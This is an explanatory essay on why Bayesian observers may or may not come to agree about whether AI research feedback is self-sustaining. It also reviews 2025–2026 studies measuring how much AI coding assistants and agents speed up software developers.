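The theorem guarantees that opinions merge in the limit, but it gives no rate. A QuantEcon lecture simulated the sceptic and the optimist watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. (For a single fixed coin, the guarantee comes from a related result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.) Their forecasts for the next toss started 78 points apart and were about one point apart after 600 tosses. But dₙ, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event, had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. The lecture approximates dₙ as 5.85 divided by the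 square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to 0.05 would take about 13,700 tosses.

The largest gap shrinks so slowly because some questions about the long run depend on a threshold. Two people whose estimates of the bias are 64% and 65% hardly differ about the next toss, but they may differ a lot about whether the long-run share of heads will exceed 64.5%. Whether r exceeds 1 is also a threshold question, so observers whose best estimates are 0.95 and 1.05 could make nearly the same forecasts for next year and still disagree about the answer.

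Opinions merge most slowly when one person thought the truth almost impossible. QuantEcon also ran 80 simulations in which the coin's bias was drawn at random from the sceptic's own prior. dₙ was below 0.30 in 14% of the runs after 500 tosses and in 68% after 2,000. In the five slowest runs, the coin landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, and the optimist had given such coins hardly any probability. At one observation a quarter, 2,000 observations would take 500 years. A good experiment on AI research would carry far more information than a coin toss, so these numbers are not a forecast, but they show that merging can take a long time even in a simple problem where both people have the right model.

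The gap also need not shrink at every step. In a five-state example from the same lecture, the distance starts at 0.20. After the first observation, the expected distance is 0.23 under one person's probabilities and 0.30 under the other's. The second observation brings it to zero. So even if two camps drift apart for a year, they may still come to agree.

### How much agreement the theorem assumes

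When there are finitely many possibilities, people can easily satisfy absolute continuity by giving each one some probability. But an endless sequence of observations can unfold in uncountably many ways, and nobody can give each a positive probability. Miller and Sanchirico illustrate the problem with the measure for a fair coin. It gives probability zero to every long-run share of heads other than 50%, even though it seems perfectly open-minded because it treats all sequences of a given length as equally likely.

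Very small differences can break the condition. Suppose Ada expects a quarterly measurement to be noise around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Ben expects the same noise around 2/√m in quarter m, and both are certain of their models. By quarter 400 the averages they expect are only a tenth of a standard deviation apart, and the gap keeps shrinking. But QuantEcon shows that in a case like this dₙ stays at 1 forever, because the small differences add up over the endless future. If Ben had expected noise around 2/m instead, the gap would have shrunk fast enough for the forecasts to merge.

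Miller and Sanchirico conclude that absolute continuity assumes most of the agreement it is supposed to explain. In a follow-up, *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), they consider two people whose priors over sequences of zeros and ones are picked at random, under a very loose definition of "random". With probability one, the two have no chance of coming to agree, even just about the next digit.

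Real forecasters, though, read the same papers and use many of the same models, so they do not pick their priors at random. Miller and Sanchirico accept that the condition is reasonable when people have settled on a family of processes with a few unknown parameters. Two observers are close to this case if they both accept the growth equation with λ and β and disagree only about the values, but they may not be if they disagree about the equation itself.

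Nielsen and Stewart worked out what happens when absolute continuity holds only in part. They assume that any finite stretch of data that is possible for Ada is also possible for Ben, and that the data eventually settle every question the two have probabilities for. Ada's measure can then be split into two parts:

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ

Here Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's measure, Pˢ gives probability 1 to something that Ben rules out, and δ (delta) is the weight on the first part. Under Nielsen and Stewart's *consensus-or-polarization law*, Ada must give probability δ to her forecasts and Ben's merging, and probability 1 − δ to dₙ rising towards 1, its maximum. These probabilities add up to 1, so she cannot expect the forecasts to settle at a moderate distance.

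For example, suppose Ben thinks a sequence comes from a coin of unknown bias and considers all biases equally likely. Ada gives that view 80% probability and gives 20% to the sequence alternating between heads and tails forever. If it alternates, Ada will soon be nearly certain of each next toss, while Ben will stay near 50% because his model can't represent the pattern. Ada should therefore give 80% probability to eventual agreement and 20% to permanent disagreement. Ben's narrower view should make him certain that they will agree, because Ada rules out nothing he considers possible.

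Nielsen and Stewart also deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. Absolute continuity is a relation between two people's measures, and in large spaces there is no single measure that everyone could use as the standard. They conclude that sharing evidence, even without limit, does not guarantee that rational people will agree.

### Whether Bayesians are too sure of themselves

Related theorems imply that Bayesians must be certain they will converge on the truth. Belot argues that this requirement forces a kind of arrogance on them.

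Suppose a record of AI progress has a 1 for each quarter in which progress speeds up and a 0 for each quarter in which it slows down. No finite part of the record can settle whether it eventually becomes constant. An observer is open-minded about this question if further data could always move their probability of a constant ending above or below 50%. Some records would keep such an observer undecided forever. One has only 1s until the observer thinks a constant ending more likely than not, then a mixture of 1s and 0s until they think it less likely, and keeps alternating in this way. Belot proves that, in a standard topological sense, most possible records have this effect on an open-minded observer. Yet the observer must give probability zero to encountering such a record.

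The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whom Zaffora Blando quotes in *Pride and Probability*, argued that the zero is the observer's own degree of belief, so it makes no sense for them to worry that the true record might be one of the exceptions. This is consistent, but it will not reassure anybody else. Simon Huttegger gives a more useful reply in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022), where he argues that most of the difficulty goes away if convergence is understood as learning from a very large but finite number of observations. Zaffora Blando adds that for several natural classes of problems, convergence is typical even in Belot's topological sense.

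Belot's construction is not a problem for most practical questions about feedback, because they have an answer within a finite time. One example is whether doubling times will shorten over the next three years. But part of the objection still holds because, as the philosopher Clark Glymour wrote in 1980, such theorems show only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will reach it. Neither strong-feedback observers nor sceptics can therefore cite the theorem as evidence that the other side will come round.

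### Which positions on feedback are dogmatic

One way to tell a dogmatic observer from a confident one is to ask what result would bring them to even odds, because only the confident one can describe such a result. Even so, the confident observer should not expect to see it. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the probabilities a person might hold later must equal the one they hold now, so someone at 2% can give at most a 4% chance to ever reaching 50%. A weak-feedback observer who says "I doubt that anything will change my mind" may just be reporting this low chance correctly.

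By this standard, the published positions are mostly confident but not dogmatic. Cunningham and colleagues allow that feedback could cross the self-sustaining threshold, and the slowdown forecast in the essay *METR Time Horizons* has a date, so it can turn out wrong. Erdil and colleagues allowed for values of r on both sides of 1, and their central estimates for software also fall on both sides, so it is hard for either camp to defend giving the other's view a prior probability of one in a million. An observer could hold such a prior only by thinking that these kinds of estimates are almost no evidence about AI research as a whole.

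Some near-zero probabilities are justified, such as the probability that r stays above 1 forever, which physical limits rule out. But those limits are no reason to give probability zero to r exceeding 1 for a few years, so the fact that nothing grows forever doesn't make an explosion impossible. Treating I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion as certain is dogmatic in the other direction, because it gives probability zero to improvements becoming harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them.

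Dogmatism is harder to notice when it comes from a model. Suppose an observer's only model assumes that research effort cannot grow without more chips for experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, progress in that model always slows down as ideas run out, so the observer has given self-sustaining feedback a probability of zero without deciding to. A model with no bottlenecks, in which ideas hardly get harder to find, rules out a slowdown in the same way. Observers can avoid this by giving the other side's model some probability. An observer who gives it 5% is only 4.2 bits of evidence from even odds, and two independent findings that each favor it with a likelihood ratio of 5 would take them past that point.

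## Disagreement that survives unlimited data because the signals are in doubt

The three laboratory reports in the earlier example brought a strong-feedback and a weak-feedback observer closer together because both knew how often such reports are positive when feedback is self-sustaining and when it is not. Real observers are rarely sure of this. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) found that two people who have doubts about their signals, meaning the observations they learn from, can watch the same data forever and still disagree, even if neither has a dogmatic prior.

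In one of their examples, a new estimate shows that people's peers influence their behaviour. An economist who thought such effects were small is more likely to blame the data or the method, and so gives the estimate less weight than a colleague would. People who follow Bayes' rule exactly can do the same if they are unsure how reliable the estimates are, so this isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

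### What an endless record can show

Suppose feedback is either self-sustaining or not, and each new AI release either beats the earlier trend or falls short of it. In each state of feedback, releases beat the trend independently with a fixed probability p. Observers are uncertain about p in both states, whereas the standard model of learning assumes they know it. Each observer has a probability density f₁(p) for how plausible they find each value of p if feedback is self-sustaining, and another, f₀(p), if it is not. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that neither density is ever zero, so no observer rules out any value of p in either state.

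After n releases, k of which beat the trend, the probability of the record if feedback is self-sustaining is

P(record | self-sustaining) = ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ f₁(p) dp

The formula for the other state has f₀ in place of f₁. As n grows, the term pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ becomes a narrow spike around the observed share k/n. With 1,000 releases and a share of 60%, for instance, the spike covers only about 3 percentage points on either side. In the limit, only the height of each density at the long-run share ρ (rho) matters. The spike itself is the same in both states, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other, leaving

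final odds = prior odds × f₁(ρ) / f₀(ρ)

Both observers therefore learn ρ exactly, but what they conclude about feedback depends on their priors and on their own ratio of densities at ρ. In the standard model, each further release multiplies the odds again, driving them to zero or infinity. Here, seeing the whole endless record is equivalent to observing the one number ρ, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, so the record supplies only a single finite likelihood ratio.

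Different priors are then enough to sustain disagreement. Suppose two observers agree that the ratio at the observed share is 4. An observer who starts at 50% ends at 80%, and one who starts at 2% ends at 7.5%. Their log-odds gap stays at 3.89, as it did with the laboratory reports, but here no further data can move both towards certainty.

### Releases that beat the trend 60% of the time

Now suppose Ada and Ben both start at 50% but have different signal models. They agree on how often releases would beat the trend in each of four cases, which depend on whether benchmarks (the standard tests of AI systems) are sound or developers increasingly tune their systems to them.

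| | Benchmarks are sound | Developers increasingly tune to benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback is self-sustaining | 60% | 80% |
| Feedback is not self-sustaining | 40% | 60% |

Suppose Ada gives odds of 4 to 1 that benchmarks are sound, and Ben gives odds of 8 to 1 that developers tune their models to them. Neither thinks the soundness of benchmarks depends on whether feedback is self-sustaining. They then see an endless series of releases, 60% of which beat the trend.

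| Releases | Ada: feedback is self-sustaining | Ben: feedback is self-sustaining | Ada: next release beats the trend | Ben: next release beats the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 54% | 68% |
| 10 | 61% | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| 50 | 79% | 12% | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 11% | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 11% | 60% | 60% |

A long record at 60% rules out the two cases in which the share would be 80% or 40%. It cannot distinguish between the other two cases, in which feedback is self-sustaining and benchmarks are sound, or feedback is not self-sustaining and there is tuning, because both would produce a share of exactly 60%. For Ada, this share is four times as likely if feedback is self-sustaining, because she thinks sound benchmarks are four times as likely as tuning. For Ben, it is one-eighth as likely. Their probabilities that feedback is self-sustaining settle at 80% and 11%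 and stay there, because one observed share cannot determine both whether feedback is self-sustaining and whether the benchmarks are sound.

Their forecasts of the next release still merge, as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires. A different record could have settled the question, since both observers would have become certain of self-sustaining feedback if the long-run share had been 80%, and certain of its absence if it had been 40%.

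In this simplified example, Ada and Ben each begin with a 50% chance of seeing a record that settles the question. If they gave some weight to every share in both states, some doubt would always remain. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, an earlier version of the work, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) proved that two people with the same densities but different priors are then certain in advance that they will never fully agree. They also proved that for some pairs of signal models and nearby priors, the gap between the two people's beliefs is sure to end up wider than it began. Each person ends up knowing the other's probability and all the other's evidence, but Aumann's theorem does not apply because they never shared a prior.

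### Why even a tiny doubt can matter

Even slight doubts about the signals can leave people with more than slight disagreements. The standard model, in which people have no such doubts, predicts that they will come to agree. Suppose Ada and Ben are certain that releases beat the trend 70% of the time if feedback is self-sustaining and 30% of the time if it is not. If 600 of 1,000 releases beat the trend, both become almost certain that feedback is self-sustaining, because 60% is closer to 70% than to 30%. But 600 is also nearly seven standard deviations below the 700 they would then expect, and they have to attribute the shortfall to chance. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since most people would start to question their model.

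Their fragility theorem shows that one can add doubts about the signals to any standard model and shrink those doubts towards zero, while the eventual disagreement stays above some fixed size. As the doubts shrink, both people become almost certain that they will disagree by at least that much, and each becomes almost certain of learning the truth personally.

A version of their example shows how both can be true. If feedback is self-sustaining, Ada expects releases to beat the trend 70.1% of the time and Ben expects 69.9%. If it is not, she expects 29.9% and he expects 30.1%. Each is 99% sure that the true share lies within 0.05 points of their own figure. The remaining 1% covers the possibility that releases carry no information about feedback, in which case any share is equally likely. Suppose the share settles at 70.1%. Ada's likelihood ratio is about 99,000, so she is practically certain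 that feedback is self-sustaining. Ben's figure was off by 0.2 points, which he can explain only by treating the releases as uninformative, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and he keeps his prior. Before the first release, each expected the share to match their own figure and the other person to learn nothing from it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), which restates the result, notes that the two final beliefs differ on every possible record.

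The example is contrived, because hardly anyone would dismiss a signal over a fifth of a percentage point. The theorem proves only that some tiny doubts have this effect. Still, it shows that someone who rightly expects to learn the truth from the data cannot conclude that everyone else will too.

Beliefs may also converge for a long time before they separate. Early data show the share only roughly, and both observers read seven beats in ten releases as a sign of feedback. The difference between 69.9% and 70.1% matters only once the record is long enough to reveal it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that small enough doubts can make this period of near-agreement last as long as one likes. In one of their calculations, the observers start with beliefs of two-thirds and one-third, and doubts of about one part in a thousand. The expected gap between their beliefs first shrinks, starts to grow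 rapidly after about 30 observations, and eventually approaches 56 percentage points.

### Heavy and light tails

With smoother doubts, the outcome depends on how much probability people give to being badly wrong about the signal. Suppose Ada expects a share of 70% if feedback is self-sustaining and 30% if it is not, while Ben expects 60% and 40%. The record settles at 70%. This is 10 points from Ben's 60% and 30 points from his 40%, so it is evidence of self-sustaining feedback for him too. The strength of that evidence depends on how much less likely he considers an error of 30 points than one of 10.

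The table compares a normal distribution of errors with a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, whose tails are much heavier. Ben starts at 50%.

| Typical size of the error Ben allows for | Ben's final probability, normal tails | Ben's final probability, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98% | 83% |
| 5 points | over 99.9999% | 88% |
| 1 point | practically 100% | 90% |

With normal tails, an error of 30 points becomes far less likely than one of 10 as Ben's doubt shrinks, so he becomes nearly certain, like Ada. With heavy tails, his likelihood ratio levels off at 9 and he never gets past 90%. If the density falls off like distance to the power −α, the ratio approaches (30/10)^α as the doubt shrinks, and here α is 2.

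Acemoglu and colleagues call the first kind of tail "rapidly varying" and the second "regularly varying". Their derivation shows that normal and exponential tails preserve agreement, while Pareto and t-distributions break it. One summary list in the published paper reverses these conclusions. The paper also puts the log-normal distribution in both groups, but by its own definitions log-normal tails are rapidly varying, so they preserve agreement.

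Heavy tails can arise in ordinary situations. A t-distribution, for example, arises when errors are normal but their typical size is uncertain, as it is for an observer who thinks benchmark figures are good to within five points but isn't sure about the five. Still, large lasting gaps of this smooth kind require people to expect quite different things from the data. If Ben had expected 69% instead of 60%, with 31% as his figure for the other state, he would have ended at 94%, 98% and 99.9% with heavy tails, for typical errors of 10, 5 and 1 points respectively.

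### Doubts about AI progress data

This model applies only to doubts that more data of the same kind cannot remove. Random noise in test scores does not qualify, because it averages out over many releases.

Tuning to benchmarks could explain why releases beat the trend. Developers know which tests buyers and journalists look at, and they can choose training data and methods that raise those scores more than they raise ability on other tasks. Tuning at a constant rate is already part of the trend, so tuning can explain scores above the trend only if it is increasing. Observers cannot tell from the scores alone whether it is.

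Training on test items has a similar effect but can happen unintentionally. If a public benchmark's questions and answers end up in the text a system learns from, the system may reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Again, this makes releases beat the trend only if the leakage is growing or new systems memorise more of what leaks. An observer who believes either is happening will think a 60% share fairly likely even without self-sustaining feedback, which raises f₀ at that share.

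Saturation can hide real progress. A system that halves its error rate from 50% to 25% gains 25 points, while one that halves it from 4% to 2% gains only 2. Near the top of the scale, progress may be accelerating even as new releases gain fewer points than the earlier trend predicted. A strong-feedback observer can therefore discount disappointing scores as reasonably as a weak-feedback observer discounts impressive ones. Moving to a harder benchmark restores the room for improvement, but observers must then decide how gains on it compare with gains on the old one. Trials of coding tools avoid this problem by timing people at work, but they raise other doubts.

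With doubts like these, more favorable evidence can make a hypothesis seem less likely. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in it help a candidate for promotion, and five help more. But if the candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. Likewise, an observer might reasonably be more suspicious of the benchmarks or the trend line if 99% of releases beat the trend on every benchmark than if 70% did.

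Observers may also doubt the people who report the data. In the 2006 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues analyse a news outlet that sees enough evidence to know the truth but may be honest, biased upwards or biased downwards. In equilibrium, a biased outlet publishes the reports an honest one would if the facts suited its bias. Suppose a reader thinks a laboratory is honest with probability 60%, always reports acceleration with probability 30%, and always denies it with probability 10%. A record reporting acceleration, however long, then has a 90% chance of appearing if acceleration is real and a 30% chance if it is not. Its likelihood ratio is 3, so it raises the reader's probability of acceleration from 50% to 75%. A second reader, who also starts at 50% but puts the three chances at 80%, 10% and 10%, gets a ratio of 9 and moves to 90%. For the first reader, a record denying acceleration would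 be stronger evidence, with a ratio of 1/7, because it would go against the more likely bias.

### What could still bring agreement

The 2006 paper proves that observers can come to agree despite large doubts about how accurate the signals are, provided they are certain that most signals match the true state. Suppose Ada and Ben both knew that most releases beat the trend when feedback is self-sustaining and most fall short when it is not. If 60% of releases beat the trend in the long run, both would be convinced that feedback is self-sustaining, even if neither knew the exact frequencies to expect. But they would need to use the same threshold. If Ben were certain that the threshold was 65% rather than 50%, the same record would make Ada certain that feedback is self-sustaining and Ben certain that it is not.

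Evidence about whether benchmarks are sound can also narrow the disagreement, and one strong study would do so more than any number of further releases. After the long record at 60%, Ada and Ben both know that feedback is self-sustaining if benchmarks are sound and not if developers tune to them, so any evidence about tuning is now evidence about feedback. Suppose a study retests the same systems on fresh, unpublished questions, and both observers think its result is ten times as likely if benchmarks are sound. Ada's probability that feedback is self-sustaining would rise from 80% to 98%, and Ben's from 11% to 56%. If the result were instead ten times as likely with tuning, hers would fall to 29% and his to 1%.

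Liang and Mu (2018), in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, give an example in which people need evidence about bias alone. One source measures the quantity of interest plus an unknown bias, a second measures that bias plus another, and a third measures only the second bias. People can learn the quantity only by combining all three, although the third source gives no information about it on its own. They also show that researchers who always pick the most useful next measurement can get stuck with a poor set of sources, because each measurement makes sources with the same biases easier to interpret. People also have to keep track of how the unknowns are connected. Loh and Phelan (2017), in *Dimensionality and Disagreement*, model people who instead keep a separate belief about each unknown. Their beliefs diverge when hard-to-interpret observations are common and converge when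 these are rare.

Independent sources help because each one multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. If two observers agree that the long-run record from each of three sources has a ratio of 4, the one who starts at 2% reaches 57%, compared with 7.5% from one source. But the doubts about each source have to be independent, and they aren't for three benchmarks if the same developers tune to all of them. The observers also have to agree on which direction the evidence points. If each source has a ratio of 4 for Ada and 1/8 for Ben, three sources would take them from 50% each to 98% and 0.2%.

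Huang (2024), in *Learning about Informativeness*, considers a source that is either informative or pure noise, with a different pattern of signals in each case. An outsider who sees the signals eventually learns which it is, but one who sees only how other people respond to them may never find out, because people can settle on the same action in both cases. This happens if the noise rarely produces signals extreme enough to break a consensus. Someone who judges AI progress by what investors and companies do, rather than by test results, is in a similar position.

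Finally, observers may learn the true state. Acemoglu and colleagues apply their model to an asset that pays a dollar in one state and nothing in the other. A buyer puts the chance of payment at two-thirds, and the owner puts it at one-third. If both knew how to interpret the coming news, the buyer would buy at once for 33 cents, for an expected gain of 33 cents. With doubts like those in the 70.1% example, the buyer expects to learn the truth and expects the owner's opinion to stay the same. Waiting is then worth more to the buyer, because it offers a two-thirds chance to pay 33 cents for a certain dollar, an expected gain of 44 cents. The disagreement ends when the asset pays or fails to pay, but by then it has delayed the trade.

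People can also learn how to interpret a source when the truth becomes known in many similar cases. Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, study people who give opinions on a series of questions, always with the same personal slant. Listeners learn a person's slant by hearing more of their opinions, and may learn more from a source they understand well than from a better-informed one. Election forecasters, for example, can correct for a pollster's known lean. Observers of AI research have no series of earlier cases in which someone established whether feedback was self-sustaining. But they can check narrower claims, such as whether systems that beat the trend on a public benchmark also beat it on questions written after their release.

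## What studies of AI coding assistants show about speed-up

Researchers can test a narrower claim, that AI helps people write software faster. AI research involves a lot of programming, so the attribution claim would be hard to defend if AI gave programmers no help. *Uplift* is the factor by which access to AI multiplies a person's or team's speed or output, so an uplift of 1 means no effect. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from 0.84 to 13, largely because researchers have measured different things. Each estimate is also open to doubts that more data of the same kind would not remove.

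### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers. They worked on 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Before each task, the developer described the work and predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, writing longer code or splitting one piece of work into several could not inflate the measured effect of AI.

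Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This is an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Developers have since replaced these tools, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. Even at the time, a strong-feedback observer could point out that only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and that people who know a mature project well are hard to help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, found evidence for five, and warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. Weak-feedback observers can still cite the finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed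 by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to discount enthusiastic reports. Kwa attributes part of this error to inexperience with AI, so the error may be smaller among people who now use AI every day.

### Why the follow-up gave unreliable data

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers were using coding agents, which can carry out a whole task instead of suggesting a few lines of code. In the results, published in February (METR 2026), tasks done with AI took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considered the figures unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

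The problems began with recruitment, as more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The trial therefore lost people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction. Those who joined chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

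For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes three of them ten times as fast and does nothing for the other seven. The ten tasks then take 14.6 hours instead of 20, an uplift of 1.37. If the developer submits only the other seven tasks to the trial, it will measure no uplift.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when the coin toss meant they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, the average for the rest will understate how long work takes without it. Agents also made time harder to record, because a developer could start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. If a task takes an hour but only 15 minutes of the developer's attention, it is unclear which figure they should write down.

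METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably higher than it had measured and had probably grown since early 2025, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much. Strong-feedback observers can therefore argue that the largest gains were in the missing tasks. However, developers who refuse to work without AI show only that they believe it helps, and the developers in the first trial believed this while AI was slowing them down.

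Researchers can avoid these problems by giving everyone the same tasks. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026) is the registration of a one-day Stanford trial at an Indian IT firm, for which the researchers randomized 6,806 employees. Programmers get no AI, a weaker Claude model or a choice of models that includes stronger ones, and everyone gets the same 14 tasks. The researchers removed any task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt, so the trial may understate uplift in ordinary jobs, where people can hand such tasks over to AI completely.

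### Faster tasks and more valuable work

The uplift of 1.37 in the example assumes that the developer does the same work as before. If AI makes 30% of that work ten times as fast, the whole takes 0.7 + 0.3/10 = 0.73 of the original time, and 1/0.73 is 1.37. Even if that 30% took no time at all, the uplift would be only 1/0.7, or 1.43.

People also change what they work on when some of their work takes less time. Suppose the developer still spends 30% of their time on the kind of task that AI speeds up, and so completes ten times as many of these tasks. There are then three reasonable answers to how much AI has helped.

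| Question | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is the old mix of work with AI? | 1/(0.7 + 0.3/10) | 1.37 |
| How much more valuable is the work the developer now does? | 10^0.3 | 2.0 |
| How many times as long would the new mix take without AI? | 0.7 + 0.3 × 10 | 3.7 |

The middle row uses the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which extra output of one kind adds less and less value unless the rest grows too. In a May note, METR (2026) showed that the gain in value lies between the other two figures if people choose their tasks well and some simplifying assumptions hold. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, such as building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but matters little to the project.

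Tasks that people would not have done without AI help explain the highest estimates. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions that seven of its staff had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, and METR treats these estimates as a soft upper limit on the staff's true uplift. When one person checked eight pieces of their own work, tasks they would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. But the person with the largest savings also ran more than two agents at once on average, and METR's trials could have missed gains from working in parallel because they randomized one task at a time.

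In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Under one wording, the median answer was 1.3 times as much value for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's first trial, which included March 2025, measured a slowdown, though among different people.

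The survey's answers were broadly consistent with one another, which is some reason to take them seriously, but respondents could all have made the same error. In the first trial, developers overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5, believing it was 1.25 when it was 0.84. If the survey's respondents did the same, their true gains in value were between 0.9 and 1.3. METR could examine public work by two of the people who reported gains of tenfold or more, and judged that both had overstated them. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. They may have corrected for a common error or overcorrected, and it is unclear from the survey alone which they did. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so respondents may also be unusually keen on AI.

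### Experiments and rollouts in companies

Companies can study far more developers than METR could recruit. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined randomized trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with access to an assistant that suggests code completions finished 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. According to MIT Sloan, output rose by 27% to 39% for junior and recently hired developers and by 8% to 13% for senior ones.

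The difference between junior and senior staff makes this result easier to reconcile with the slowdown METR found, since METR studied only experts. It also gives weak-feedback observers a reason to expect small gains among experienced AI researchers. But code completion is an early form of AI assistance, and the difference may not be the same for agents.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as the company introduced Claude Code and a similar agent, GitHub Copilot CLI. It measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone has accepted. Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. Their colleagues already had AI assistance in their code editors, so this is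 the gain from adding agents to older AI tools, and it understates the total effect of AI.

Microsoft did not choose the adopters at random. Engineers who had been more productive beforehand were more likely to try Copilot CLI, and the odds of trying it were about three times as high for engineers whose colleagues under the same senior manager included many users. Even with the statistical adjustments, a sceptic can therefore suspect that busy people and busy teams would have merged more pull requests anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that some earlier randomised field experiments found no significant change in merged pull requests, while another found a significant rise.

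### Code written and software delivered

A merged change is still several steps from being software that someone uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

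After developers adopted interactive agents, which work alongside them, they wrote 741% more lines of code and made 65% more pull requests. But they put out only 20% more releases, the packaged versions meant for users. Adding autocomplete raises the gain in releases to about 30%. Autonomous agents don't contribute to this figure because they can't release software directly, according to MIT Sloan.

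Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases, that extra code cannot easily replace. They also found more new apps in four online marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data don't show which. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), another study of public activity, found similar growth but cautioned that it does not establish how much usable software people produced or whether agents caused the increase.

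A weak-feedback observer takes these results to show that writing code was never the main constraint. A strong-feedback observer can reply that each release may now contain more, that the data leave out software that companies build for their own use, and that review will speed up once AI can do more of it. Review is still an obstacle. METR reported in a March 2026 entry in its *Notes* that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

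In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, three days after it became available. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to test whether a better model gets more work done, comparing 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had not. Most of the 297 switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on a harder coding benchmark. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of their pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

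Merge rates had little room to rise, though. Before Fable 5's release, these developers already merged 93% of their pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the study, the person who opened the request performed 95% of the merges, so most did not need anyone else's approval. The developers had another strong model throughout, so the result doesn't show how they would have done without AI.

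Hua's other measure, pull requests merged per week, has no such ceiling. Over six model upgrades in 2026, developers who switched merged 2.4% more per week than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This is evidence against a large immediate jump in output from each upgrade. But the interval is consistent with gains of 5% per upgrade, which would compound to 28% after five. The comparison also covers only one week after each switch, so it could miss gains that take longer to appear.

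### From staff uplift to the pace of research

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer also measures code written, and the company itself thinks it overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa argues that the uplift is still above 2, assuming that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, eight times as much code then multiplies a researcher's output by 8^0.5, or 2.83, even if AI helps with nothing else.

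Kwa also considered how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If it couldn't at all, researchers would have had no use for eight times as much code, and code output could at most have doubled. Across a wide range of less extreme assumptions, the estimate stays within 3% of 2.83. But this reasoning depends on researchers choosing the work that most advances their research, and some may write extra code because they enjoy it.

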